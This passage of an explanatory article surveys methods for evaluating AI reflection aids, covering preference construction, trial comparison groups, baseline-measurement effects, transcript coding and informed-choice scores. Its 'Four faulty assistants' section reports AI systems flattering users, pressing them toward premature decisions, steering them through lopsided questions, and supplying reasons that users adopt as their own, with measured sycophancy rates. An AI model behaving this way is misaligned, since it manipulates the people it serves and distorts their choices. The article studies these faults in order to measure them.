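# Measuring whether an AI reflection aid helped users form better preferences

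## What a reflection aid is and why there is no correct answer to score it against

A reflection aid is a tool, today usually a conversational AI, that helps people work out what they want and why, without deciding for them. Some companies and research groups build assistants for this purpose, and many people use a general chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorted about 639,000 conversations with the AI company's chatbot, Claude. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and about a quarter of those conversations concerned work and career.

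Evaluating a reflection aid means finding out whether the people who used it formed better preferences than they would have formed without it. There is no record of what a person really wants, so evaluators use indirect measures, all of which can mislead, such as whether a choice fits the person's stated values, whether the person later regrets it, and how well the person reasoned.

Suppose a user named Ruth is offered a better-paid job in another city, but her parents and sister live ten minutes from her flat. She talks the offer over with an AI assistant for an hour, and by the end she feels clearer and says she will take the job. The assistant may well have helped her, but it may well have talked her into it, or she might have reached the same view by going for a walk.

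### Systems in use

Many reflection aids are journaling tools. *Reflective Agency*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), compares six commercial apps: Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper. They differ mostly in whether the user or the app does the interpreting. Day One supplies templates and leaves the writing to the user, whereas Mindsera summarizes the user's state of mind, with figures such as 25% stress and 75% frustration. Similar research prototypes include ExploreSelf, which generates new questions as the user writes, and MindScape, which adapts its prompts to sleep and location data (*Watching AI Think*, 2026). In *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), a review of language-model tools for tracking and reflecting on emotions, 13 of the studies (28.9%) involved journaling support.

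*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower kind of reflection, about careers. It analyses the transcripts of an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, that led young adults through four days of exercises. Participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps, and then imagined their future selves.

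Decision dialogue comes closest to Ruth's case. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) coined the term "pre-decision reflection" for what people do before they commit to a decision, and complained that chatbots often steer users towards solutions instead. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians and colleagues (2026) built an agent that asks questions and declines to give advice. They give the example of a job offer that requires relocation. One person works through salary and finances but hardly thinks about distance from family, while another dwells on excitement and fear of regret and forgets the logistics.

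Their agent uses a running count of the user's thoughts to choose its questions. The user first writes down her thoughts alone. A language model sorts them into internal ones (feelings, personal values), external ones (facts, constraints, other people) and experiential ones (what happened last time), and links any elaborating details to the thoughts they support. Each category's score is its number of thoughts plus its number of elaborations. If Ruth has written five well-developed thoughts about pay and rent and one bare line about missing her sister, the external score is high and the internal score is 1. At each turn, the agent either asks about the neglected category ("What are your gut feelings about…?") or asks her to develop a thought she has expressed but barely developed. It chooses between these with a fixed probability.

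### The evaluator's vocabulary

A preference here is a ranking of particular options, such as Ruth preferring the new job to staying. A value is a lasting concern that gives her reasons for such rankings, such as security or time with family. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses four finer categories: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. Ruth may want to escape a dull office, aim to save for a deposit, think of herself as a dependable daughter, and value both achievement and kindness. These may favour different cities.

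Ground truth is a correct answer, known independently, that an evaluator can check a measure against. The maker of a maths tutor has the answer key, and the maker of a program that reads scans for tumours can wait for the biopsy results, but Ruth's evaluator has no such answer to check against.

A randomised trial assigns people at random to the aid or to something else, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. Simply comparing users with non-users would mix up the assistant's effect with people's reasons for using it, because those who seek out an AI assistant may already be more torn than those who don't. The career trial that Nepal and colleagues drew on randomly assigned participants to either the agent or a static form with nearly identical questions.

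Trials usually report their findings as a standardised effect size, most commonly Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If people who used an assistant average 30 on a 100-point scale of felt uncertainty, the others average 35, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* is 5/20, or 0.25. Standardising lets researchers compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a five-point one, but it doesn't show whether the 5-point difference matters to anyone.

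A reliable measure gives consistent results across occasions or scorers. Nepal and colleagues had two coders independently label 100 of the career agent's turns, and reported their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was .80 for whether the agent was demanding a decision, but only .34 for whether it was challenging the participant. The .34 understates the coders' agreement because challenges were rare, and agreeing that something rare is absent raises kappa very little. A version of the statistic that corrects for rarity was .86.

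A measure is valid if it reflects the quality it is named after, which reliability does not guarantee. In the Reflecti-Mate study, software counted words associated with reasoning, emotion and intuition. Such a count is perfectly reliable, since the same text always yields the same number. But Tarvirdians and colleagues warn that the words people use are not direct evidence of the kind of thinking behind them. Most of the difficulty in evaluating reflection aids concerns validity, because the scores are often consistent enough but people disagree about what they measure.

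### Preferences that form during the asking

An answer key requires an answer that existed before the test, and many psychologists doubt that one exists for decisions like Ruth's. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues that people form their preferences when asked instead of recalling existing ones, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs and careers. The way someone asks affects the preferences they form.

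His main evidence comes from gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, researchers offered people pairs of bets. In one typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between them. When they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. The leading explanation is that asking people for a price draws their attention to the amounts of money at stake.

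Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit this result. They listed thirteen ways in which it might be an artefact, and found that it survived their controls. Later experimenters eliminated it in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ruth will have none of these, because she will move at most once.

If the finding extends from casino chips to careers, she might rank her options differently when asked "How much more would they have to pay you to leave?" than when asked "Which of these two lives do you want?", though both are fair questions. There is some evidence from job choices too. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to rate features of jobs, such as a short commute, a private office, a higher salary and a longer holiday, before showing them any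 offers. The students then chose between two imaginary firms. One paid slightly more and gave better holidays; the other had the shorter commute and the private office. The researchers also told each student that one firm was in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial district, and varied which firm had the better location. Location largely determined which firm they chose. Students who picked the firm with the private office now rated private offices and short commutes more highly than they had a few minutes earlier, and the ratings of students who picked the other firm moved the opposite way, although nobody had told them anything new about offices or commuting.

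A second experiment removed the difference in location and told students to hold off deciding, because one of the firms might soon disappear in a takeover. Their ratings began to shift before they had decided. The evidence here is weaker, because the early shift was statistically reliable only for students who went on to choose the better-paying firm. The offers were also hypothetical and the shifts modest. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone evaluating an assistant, because the students became more consistent in their views and felt confident without any aid. If they had spent those minutes with a chatbot, evaluators would have credited the chatbot with these changes.

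Not everyone fully accepts the third umpire's view. The consumer researcher Itamar Simonson has argued that people also have inherent preferences, which do not depend on how anyone asks. A published reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, objects that this notion is unclear and that stable preferences are compatible with construction, so the dispute is partly about how much exists beforehand. A middle position seems reasonable. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes reflection as a process that turns latent values into concrete preferences. This would mean that Ruth cared about her family and about security long before the job offer, but that her ranking of the two cities is new. An evaluator can use those values, because Ruth can state them before the conversation starts. But they do not determine a correct answer, because they support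 both options and Ruth decides how much weight to give each value during the conversation. Such weights can change, as the students' importance ratings did.

Kanwal and Tran put the difficulty into symbols. In the usual setup a person's preferences are a fixed target outside the system. In theirs, the preferences θ at one moment depend on what came before, including what the assistant did:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

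Here *x* is the state of the world, *b* the person's beliefs about it, *a* the assistant's action and *m* the way the system presents things. If an evaluator scores Ruth's choice against her preferences at the end of the conversation, an assistant can raise the score either by helping her find an option that suits her or by changing her preferences to fit an option. If the evaluator instead uses her preferences from the start, every real change of mind counts as a failure, even though changing one's mind is much of what reflection is for.

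One could try to avoid the problem by requiring the assistant to do at least as well as silence, judged by every set of preferences she might have. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion of this kind, from work by Carroll and colleagues, and point out that doing nothing always meets it. In practice, an assistant following it would often do nothing.

Slovic looks for the standard elsewhere, in the process by which people build a preference. He quotes a suggestion that those who ask about values should work "not as archaeologists" uncovering what is there but as architects, helping to build something defensible. He also allows that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have derived them thoughtfully. Ruth might reason well and go, or reason well and stay. (Some philosophers would say that the right answer is whatever she would want if she were fully informed and thinking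 clearly, but nobody can interview that person either.)

### Five meanings of "better"

If there is no single correct answer, the definition of "better preferences" matters a good deal, but evaluations often leave it vague. Kanwal and Tran want changes in a person's preferences to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in sound beliefs, free of manipulation and empowering. A slightly different division is more useful for evaluating a reflection aid.

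Ruth's preference might be better informed, because she has found out what flats cost near the new office and how long the train home takes. It might be more coherent, in that her ranking of the jobs fits her other preferences and the values behind them. Kanwal and Tran give an example of incoherence that fits her case, in which a person pursues income to support a family but finds that the work undermines family life. Ruth might also endorse the preference on reflection, meaning that she approves of it after considering how she came to hold it. It might be more her own, meaning that it rests on reasons she recognises and arrived at herself. Kim and colleagues make this the first principle of their framework for journaling tools, which requires insight to come from within the user. Finally, the preference might be better for her life, whatever she thinks of it.

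A conversation can easily improve one of these qualities while worsening another. Suppose Ruth has a coherent view in favour of moving, then learns that the new employer dismissed a tenth of its staff last year. She is now better informed but her view is less coherent, and an evaluator who measured only coherence would record that the conversation did harm. If the assistant instead gives her a finished comparison of the two cities, already weighted, that may be the quickest way to inform her, but it leaves less of the reasoning to her.

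Even without an AI involved, it is hard to say whether a preference is Ruth's own. She may want to stay because she has always been the one who looks after her parents, and her upbringing may have given her that reason. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship which holds that preferences about work and care, formed under unequal conditions, cannot be taken at face value. Ruth could sincerely stay for that reason and be worse off for twenty years. People also tend to think more highly of an option once they have chosen it, particularly when their initial preference was weak, so a year from now she might endorse whichever choice she made. Her approval would be real, but an evaluator could learn very little from it about which choice was better.

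Designers sometimes specify what they count as success. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an assistant that prepares people to discuss public policy. The instructions define success as users being able to explain their view, separate what they know from what they assume, and understand the opposing case without having to agree with it. They also forbid the assistant to persuade users or teach them the correct answer. An evaluator can hold the designers to this definition, which covers information and reasoning but not whether anyone's life improves. The career trial is harder to interpret. Its questionnaires covered both commitment to a plan and openness to alternatives, and it offered no interpretation of whether some of the differences it found were good or bad for users. Anthropic says that what good guidance from an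 AI means, and how to measure it, remain open questions.

### Four faulty assistants

Before running a trial, an evaluator can ask which bad assistants would score well on a proposed measure. Four bad assistants, all with real counterparts, are especially useful for this check.

The first flatters Ruth. It praises her courage when she leans towards the job and her loyalty when she leans towards staying, and she leaves confident and pleased. Anthropic's analysis cites a model telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Its automatic grader found this general kind of flattery, known as sycophancy, in 9% of guidance conversations with Claude, and in 18% of those where the user had pushed back. Instructions may not prevent it. The designers of the career agent told it not to be overly agreeable, but Nepal and colleagues found praise or reassurance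 in 51.7% of its turns. Many of those were brief openers such as "Great", but even without them the share was about a third.

A second assistant presses for a decision. When Ruth says she is torn, it asks which option feels right, and when she says she would like a week to think, it asks which way she is leaning today. This risks premature closure, which is settling on an option before weighing the considerations that could change the choice. The career agent also once asked a participant to pick between seeking advice and applying widely for jobs. The participant wanted to do both, and the agent approved but then asked which one they would realistically try first. The participant guessed at seeking advice, maybe next week, and a tally of decisions reached would count that answer as a success.

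An assistant can also steer a user toward one option without arguing for it. If it asks Ruth four questions about her career for every one about her family, each question can be fair and all the answers can be hers, but she will still finish with a longer list of reasons to go. A single transcript might show nothing wrong, and the bias would be visible only across many users. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment designed to detect this kind of shift. The researchers randomly assigned 200 adults either to talk through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, introduced as a thinking partner, or to read a fixed AI-written response to the same dilemma. All participants answered a questionnaire about their own values in each of the experiment's three phases.

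The last one supplies ready-made reasons. Ruth types a few untidy lines, and the assistant replies that she is someone who honours her roots but has outgrown them. She likes the sentence, and a week later she gives it to a friend as her explanation. This fault differs from favouring one option, because the assistant could have written an equally graceful sentence for staying. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes long exchanges about careers, dating and spending in which users often adopted the AI's moral language and prescriptions as their own standards, without independent reasoning. An evaluator who scores how well people can explain their choices might rate these users the highest in the sample.

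Borrowed sentences can also help users. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people read AI rewordings of their own reflections and often felt that another version of themselves had written the text. One found that it made clearer "the person that I want to be". Another felt the voice was wrong and wanted to keep deciding for themselves how to feel and what to do.

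## Setting up a fair comparison

The evaluator should first write down which sense of "better" the assistant's makers are claiming. "Users will know more about both options" and "users will decide for reasons they recognise as their own" need different measures, and sometimes different comparison groups. A vague claim also lets people choose whichever measure favours the assistant after they see the results. Suppose an evaluator uses nine unrelated measures to test an assistant that has no effect, and accepts any difference that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. The probability that at least one measure shows such a difference is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

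Preregistration helps readers tell a planned test from one that somebody ran after looking at the results. Before collecting data, researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcome and planned analysis. Nepal and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They wrote down two predictions before opening their exit-survey data, and reported both even though neither held up.

### Recruiting and assigning people

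A trial of a reflection aid needs people like Ruth, who has a real job offer and a deadline, because someone who imagines an offer for a study gives up nothing by accepting it. For *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) recruited 62 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and accepted only those who were in the middle of a big life decision.

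Real decisions vary a lot, which makes participants hard to compare. If one participant is considering a divorce and another a mortgage, the evaluator can't give them the same factual quiz. Restricting the trial to job offers would make comparison easier but recruitment slower. Payment also complicates the trial, because some people will join for the money and care little about the help.

Before randomly assigning participants, the evaluator should record what each person is deciding, when they must decide and how far along they are. Someone who has nearly accepted an offer may respond differently from someone who received one yesterday. Once the assistant has influenced them, it is too late to record how far along they were at the start.

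### What each comparison would prove

*Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials* (Goldberg, Sun and colleagues, 2023) sorts the comparisons used in trials of health apps into eleven types and grades the strength of each. Five comparisons matter most for a reflection aid.

The simplest comparison is with no aid, where Ruth carries on as she would have anyway. If assistant users do better than this group, the whole package works better than carrying on, but the cause could be spending twenty minutes on the problem or expecting to be helped. Goldberg and colleagues put this comparison in the lowest of their five grades, though they consider it reasonable early in development. Some people in this group may also use a chatbot at home, since nothing stops them, so the evaluator should ask what they used.

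Waiting-list participants get the assistant later, which seems kinder than withholding it but can distort the result. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, sent the same personalised feedback to 185 problem drinkers. They told half that the feedback was the intervention, and the other half that it was information to have while they waited four weeks for the intervention. Four weeks later, 27.6% of the first group were drinking within safe limits, against 13.6% of those told to wait. That outcome was unplanned, and the three planned ones showed no overall difference. The evidence of distortion was clearer among people who had already begun to change, where those told to wait averaged 21.4 drinks a week and those told they had received the intervention averaged 14.5. If Ruth hears that an AI coach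 will be available next month, she may well put off thinking until then.

People can also improve while they wait. In *Two in one* (2025), a trial of an online programme for chronic pain and depression, the waiting group improved notably, perhaps because taking part made people reflect on and track their symptoms. *Effects of a drinking motives and readiness to change tailored digital alcohol* (2025), a trial protocol, proposes one way to avoid the problem, which is to put people on a waiting list without telling them. They learn of the programme only when their part in the trial is over.

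Comparing the assistant with a written form that has the same questions is a much harder test. If assistant users do better than people who filled in the form, the conversation itself added something. A buyer should care about this comparison because a form costs almost nothing to run. The two tasks need to take similar effort, which researchers can check by counting words. In the career-reflection trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed, people using the form wrote about 1,440 words each and people talking to the agent wrote about 1,430.

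Having a control group chat with the same AI about an unrelated subject, such as films or cooking, helps separate the effect of reflection from the pleasure of talking to something responsive. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* that trials often compare an engaging chatbot with something dull, such as minimal educational material, which can inflate the apparent benefit. A difference between the reflection and unrelated-chat groups would show that the subject of the conversation matters. However, people who signed up for help with a decision will notice that they are discussing films, so the two groups will have different expectations.

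Finally, the assistant can be compared with a human coach. Beating the coach would be impressive, but a tie is hard to interpret, because it could mean that both helped or that neither did. *Methodological approaches and author-reported limitations in evaluation studies of digital health technologies* (2025), a review, makes the general point that a trial against another active treatment measures only relative benefit. Adding a third group that gets no help would show which explanation is right. The evaluator should also say in advance how large a gap would still count as a tie, since a small trial can easily fail to detect a real difference.

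The choice of comparison can decide the result. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2026) pooled trials of group therapy and reported effects as Hedges' *g*, which is similar to Cohen's *d*. The effect was 0.89 against waiting lists and minimal attention, 0.28 against usual care and −0.12 against other active treatments, and only the first was statistically significant. These figures come from different trials, which may have differed in other ways, so the choice of comparison may not explain all of the variation.

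### The goal-setting trial

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, ran two of these comparisons at once. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and US to three groups and asked each person to set three career goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. The second answered written questions on the same topics, including their background, what energised them and their priorities. The third set goals without support. Two weeks later, participants rated statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan" from 1 to 7.

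Progress averaged 3.45 with the AI coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. The coach's lead over no support was statistically significant (*d* = 0.33), but its lead over the questionnaire was not (*d* = 0.08). If Schimpf and colleagues had left out the questionnaire, they would have credited the AI with a gain of 0.43 points, even though the questionnaire group achieved about three-quarters of that gain without it. However, they did not show that the two were equal. Given the standard error of the difference, the AI could be anywhere from a quarter of a point worse than the questionnaire to nearly half a point better.

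Satisfaction ratings taken straight after the session would have suggested a clear win for the AI coach, although later progress scores barely differed. Participants said how likely they were to recommend the system to a friend, on a scale from 0 to 10. The AI coach averaged 6.83, the questionnaire 5.47 and no support 4.73, which put the AI ahead of the questionnaire by *d* = 0.52 and of no support by *d* = 0.86. Two weeks later, it no longer had a significant lead over the questionnaire. The flattering assistant from Ruth's case would do well on these ratings too.

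Satisfaction ratings measure the experience of using the product, so they shouldn't count as evidence that users formed better preferences. They still have some value, because people who gave higher ratings also tended to report more progress (a correlation of .30), and an aid that people abandon can't help them.

Even goal progress is some way from that claim, because someone can make excellent progress towards a goal they should never have set. The closest measure in the trial was self-concordance, which scores how far a person pursues a goal for reasons of their own. Participants rated four kinds of reason from 1 to 5: enjoyment (intrinsic), personal importance (identified), guilt or pride (introjected) and outside pressure (external). The score is

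$$(\text{intrinsic} + \text{identified}) - (\text{introjected} + \text{external})$$

and runs from −8 to +8. If Ruth rated her reasons for moving 4, 5, 2 and 3, she would score 4. The three groups averaged 2.04 with the AI, 1.92 with the questionnaire and 1.76 with no support, and these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI made people feel more held accountable than the questionnaire did (*d* = 0.43), and people who felt more accountable reported more progress. Schimpf and colleagues regard this as the AI's clearest added value. The evidence that feeling accountable led to more progress is weaker, since nobody was randomly assigned to feel accountable, and the AI's lead over the questionnaire had largely disappeared after two weeks. Accountability is also a doubtful benefit in a reflection aid. Ruth, for example, might go through with the move partly because she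 had told Leon she would.

Although the task was to set career goals, 40.3% of the goals in the AI group were about other things, such as fitness or personal finance, compared with 10.6% in the questionnaire group. Leon's instructions allowed it to follow users who had other priorities. A good reflection aid may be right to do this, but it means the two groups' progress scores measure progress on somewhat different kinds of goal.

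### When to measure, and what a baseline does

The evaluator should fix the measurement times in advance and keep them the same for every group. For Ruth, these might be the end of the session, two weeks later, and some months after she has moved or turned the job down. An assistant may make people decide sooner, so that on any given date more of its users have decided. This can skew the comparison, because people often feel differently after deciding. The evaluator can check for this by recording whether and when each person decided.

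Measuring people before they use the assistant can itself prompt reflection. A baseline questionnaire might ask Ruth how important it is to live near her family, how much she cares about pay and how sure she feels. A reflection aid would ask much the same questions, so everyone who fills in the questionnaire, including the no-aid group, has already done some reflecting. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, describe a similar problem with pedometers in an exercise trial. If the programme works partly by having people watch their step counts, a control group given pedometers to measure their steps also receives part of the programme.

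A baseline questionnaire can hide a real benefit of the aid, but it can also prepare people to benefit from the aid. The Solomon four-group design tests for both effects. Researchers randomly assign people to the aid or the comparison, and also randomly assign half of each group to skip the baseline questionnaire. Everyone completes the follow-up.

McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, reviewed ten studies that used this design. The most striking result came from a Norwegian study that trained school students to teach their peers about sex. Six months later, the researchers asked those who had been sexually active before the study whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex:

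| | Completed baseline questionnaire | Skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70% (51 of 73) | 43% (21 of 49) |
| No training | 51% (76 of 148) | 52% (69 of 133) |
| Difference | +19 points | −9 points |

The training had no apparent benefit without the questionnaire, and the questionnaire had no effect by itself, as the "No training" row shows. The Norwegian researchers concluded that the training worked only when students first had a chance to reflect on their own behaviour. An ordinary trial would have missed this because it would have produced only the middle column, where the training looks successful.

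The groups were small, more students dropped out of some than others, and the pattern had faded by twelve months. Another of the ten studies showed the opposite pattern. Home visits raised attendance at cervical screening by 6 points among women whom researchers had interviewed first and by 13 points among the rest, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. McCambridge and colleagues found too little good evidence to say whether baseline measurement generally biases trials.

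French and colleagues would reserve the four-group design for trials with several warning signs, including self-reported outcomes, short follow-up and measures that resemble the intervention. A trial of a reflection aid could easily have all three. But the design needs a large sample, because detecting that the aid's effect depends on the questionnaire takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of the aid itself. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* (2026) used the design with 120 students, and only 25 to 29 in each group completed the follow-up, so it could have detected only a very large dependence.

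French and colleagues also suggest running a large trial without a baseline and relying on randomisation to balance the groups. But some measures need a record of what Ruth valued before the conversation, and this design doesn't provide one. A four-group trial provides that record for half the participants. If the assistant helps only people who filled in the questionnaire, its makers could build those questions into the product.

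### Drop-out and blinding

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable as people drop out. Of the 517 people in the goal-setting trial, Schimpf and colleagues analysed 323. Losses between the first session and the follow-up were similar across groups, but 53 of the 84 people who didn't finish the first session were in the questionnaire group, where the software made everyone stay for at least 20 minutes. Those who finished it may have been more patient or more motivated than the average person in the AI group, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it was.

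Evaluators can reduce the problem by setting the same minimum time for everyone and following up with people who quit. They should also analyse everyone in the group they were originally assigned to, and test how much the result depends on assumptions about the missing answers. If Ruth closes the chat after five minutes because it annoys her, that is a result of using the assistant, and leaving her out makes the assistant look better.

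Ruth will know whether she is talking to a chatbot or filling in a form, so researchers can't blind her to which one she was given. Blinding is easier when the comparison is between two versions of the same assistant. In the Reflecti-Mate study, Tarvirdians and colleagues compared their agent with a version that had the same aims but kept no running profile of the user's thoughts, and didn't tell participants which version they had. This is a strong test of the profile, but it can't show whether either version is better than no agent.

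Scorers, by contrast, can usually work without knowing who was in which group. Schimpf and colleagues had a language model rate how specific each goal was, from 0 to 4, from its text alone. "Find a new job" would score 1, for a clear outcome with no date, and "apply for five jobs by 31 March" would score 4. Goals from the AI group averaged 2.04, against 0.85 for the questionnaire and 0.75 for no support. The comparison was still unfair, because Leon had helped word the AI group's goals and the scores partly reflect its drafting. The scorer was also a Claude model, and Schimpf and colleagues recommend checking such ratings against human ones.

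### Checking what the assistant did

If a trial finds no benefit, the idea behind the assistant may be wrong, or the assistant may not have done what its designers intended. Evaluators can find out which only by checking the transcripts. Nepal and colleagues developed a procedure for this that other evaluators could copy. They wrote a codebook of things the agent might do in a turn, such as praising, advising or demanding a decision. They used the turns on which their two human coders agreed as an answer key for testing language models. They let a model code a category only if it agreed with the key nearly as well as the two people agreed with each other, and they set this rule before seeing any scores. The chosen models then coded all 17,930 turns, and the researchers compared the results with the agent's written instructions.

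The key leaves out the turns on which people disagreed, so the models' accuracy on the hardest cases is unknown. But the main findings were clear. The agent mostly followed rules that could be checked by counting, such as a two-sentence limit, which 72% of its replies met. Its instructions also told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged participants in only 1.2% of its turns, and more than half of participants were never challenged. An earlier version challenged participants about as often, though its instructions didn't mention challenging. So the trial wasn't a test of a challenging agent, despite the instructions.

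Averages can also hide large differences between users. The agent praised one person in 24% of its turns and another in 73%, so two people in the same group could have very different conversations. Nepal and colleagues recommend instructions that can be checked, such as a limit of one praising phrase per reply. A useful instruction for Ruth's assistant might be to raise at least one consideration against whichever option she favours.

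Transcripts can also show whether users are repeating the assistant's words. Only two of 6,491 participant turns shared more than a fifth of their wording with the agent's two previous turns. This suggests that outright copying was rare, but the check would miss Ruth paraphrasing the assistant's idea, or repeating its sentence to a friend a week later.

A trial's results apply to the version of the assistant it tested. Companies update their models and instructions, sometimes during a trial, so the evaluator should record the exact model, instructions and settings, and keep them fixed where possible. New instructions may matter even when the model stays the same. The career agent asked each participant to settle on something 4.8 times on average under its first set of instructions and 10.1 times under its second, although the two groups of participants also differed. Checking transcripts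 from a new version takes far less time than following people for months, and can show whether the assistant still behaves like the one in the trial. If it doesn't, its makers need a new trial before repeating the original claim.

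## Scoring whether choices are informed and match stated values

Once Ruth has made her choice, an evaluator can check whether she knew the relevant facts and whether the choice fits what she says matters to her. These checks cover two of the meanings of "better", namely better informed and more coherent.

Medical researchers developed most of the methods while testing patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out a health decision, give the evidence and help people clarify what matters to them. Patients often face choices like Ruth's. If surgery and radiotherapy offer about the same chance of survival, nobody can say which one a patient should want, but researchers can check whether the patient understood both and picked the one that suits her values. They call the second check values-choice congruence.

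### Testing what people know

Knowledge is easier to score than the match between choices and values, because most factual questions have a known correct answer. The usual test is a handful of true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013) specify factual questions in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* because people can feel informed without being so. They found 59 knowledge tests in 86 trials of decision aids, and researchers had written 36 of the tests from scratch for their own trials.

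Someone still has to decide which facts a person must know to count as informed. *Common methods of measuring 'informed choice' in screening participation* (Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues, 2016) points out that a woman may know that breast screening saves lives without knowing that it saves about one life for every 200 women screened. Researchers disagree about whether she needs to know the number, and some dispute the number itself. Patients also differ in what they want to know. In one surgical trial, 88% wanted to hear about the short-term effects on their daily activities, but only 62% wanted the technical details.

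A further problem is that people bring different decisions to a reflection aid. Before the conversation, an evaluator could ask each participant to list the facts that would affect her choice, then quiz her on them afterwards. Ruth might list the rent near the new office and the length of the train journey home. But her list would leave out anything she hadn't thought of, such as whether the new employer has been dismissing staff, so the evaluator should add a few standard questions for everyone with a job offer.

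An assistant can raise knowledge scores by reciting the facts just before the quiz, even if users forget them within days. Repeating the quiz a few weeks later would reveal this. An assistant can also raise scores with true facts that all favour one option, unless the quiz covers both options equally.

### Predicting a choice from stated values

Sepucha and colleagues describe congruence scoring in three steps. The evaluator asks what matters to the person, records what she chose, and calculates how well the two match. Researchers disagree most about how to do the calculation.

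The simplest method is to check whether people got the option they said they preferred. Two of the trials in their review asked patients which treatment they preferred and counted how many received it. This makes sense in a hospital, where a doctor may overrule the patient. Ruth makes her own choice, so she will nearly always get the option she says she prefers, and a match is almost no evidence that her preference fits her values.

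Regression starts from the values. Participants rate how much they care about various things, and a statistical model estimates how well those ratings predict who chose what. For a group of people with job offers, it might be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{family} + \beta_2\,\text{pay} + \beta_3\,\text{interest}$$

where *p* is the probability of accepting the offer and the model estimates the β coefficients from the group's own choices. If the ratings predict choices better among people who used the assistant than among the others, the evaluator concludes that the assistant's users chose more in line with their values.

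This assumes that caring about family affects everyone's choice in the same direction and by the same amount. That kind of assumption is plausible for a hundred women considering the same drug, but job offers differ, and some people's new job will be closer to their parents. Any stable pattern also scores well under this method. If everyone who cared most about family moved away from them, β₁ would be strongly negative and the model would still predict well, so the evaluator has to check that each coefficient has a sensible sign.

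Weighted attribute scores give a prediction for each person. Suppose Ruth divides 100 points among the things that matter to her, giving 50 to being near her family, 30 to pay and 20 to interesting work. She also rates how well each option does on each of them, from 0 to 10:

| | Weight | Move | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near family | 50 | 2 | 9 |
| Pay | 30 | 9 | 5 |
| Interesting work | 20 | 8 | 5 |
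| Weighted average | | 5.3 | 7.0 |

Moving scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.3 and staying scores 7.0, so her stated values favour staying. An evaluator would record a mismatch if she moved.

The arithmetic assumes that the list is complete and that enough money can make up for any amount of distance. If Ruth's father were seriously ill, she could coherently let that decide the matter, whatever the salary. The weights also depend on how the evaluator asks for them. If Ruth rated each item from 1 to 10 instead of dividing up points, she could call all three very important, and the weights would hardly distinguish between the options. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, found that different exercises led people to give different answers about which features mattered most, as Slovic's work on constructed preferences suggests they would.

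### The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice

Theresa Marteau and colleagues published the best-known informed-choice index, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice (MMIC), in 2001. It combines knowledge and congruence in a single result. People deciding whether to have a screening test answer eight knowledge questions. They also rate the test on four seven-point scales, such as "a bad thing" to "a good thing", which add up to an attitude score from 4 to 28. In the original version, more than 4 correct answers counts as good knowledge, and an attitude score above 22 counts as positive. A choice is informed if the person has good knowledge and either takes the test with a positive attitude or declines it with a negative one.

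Suppose two pregnant women, Anna and Carol, each answer six of the eight questions correctly and accept a screening test. Anna rates her attitude 6, 6, 6 and 5, for a total of 23. Carol rates hers 6, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 21. Anna's choice counts as informed but Carol's does not, because Carol's total counts as a negative attitude towards the test she accepted, even though all her ratings are on the favourable side of the scale. If she had refused the test, her choice would have counted as informed.

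Moving the cut-off changes the verdict without any change in either woman:

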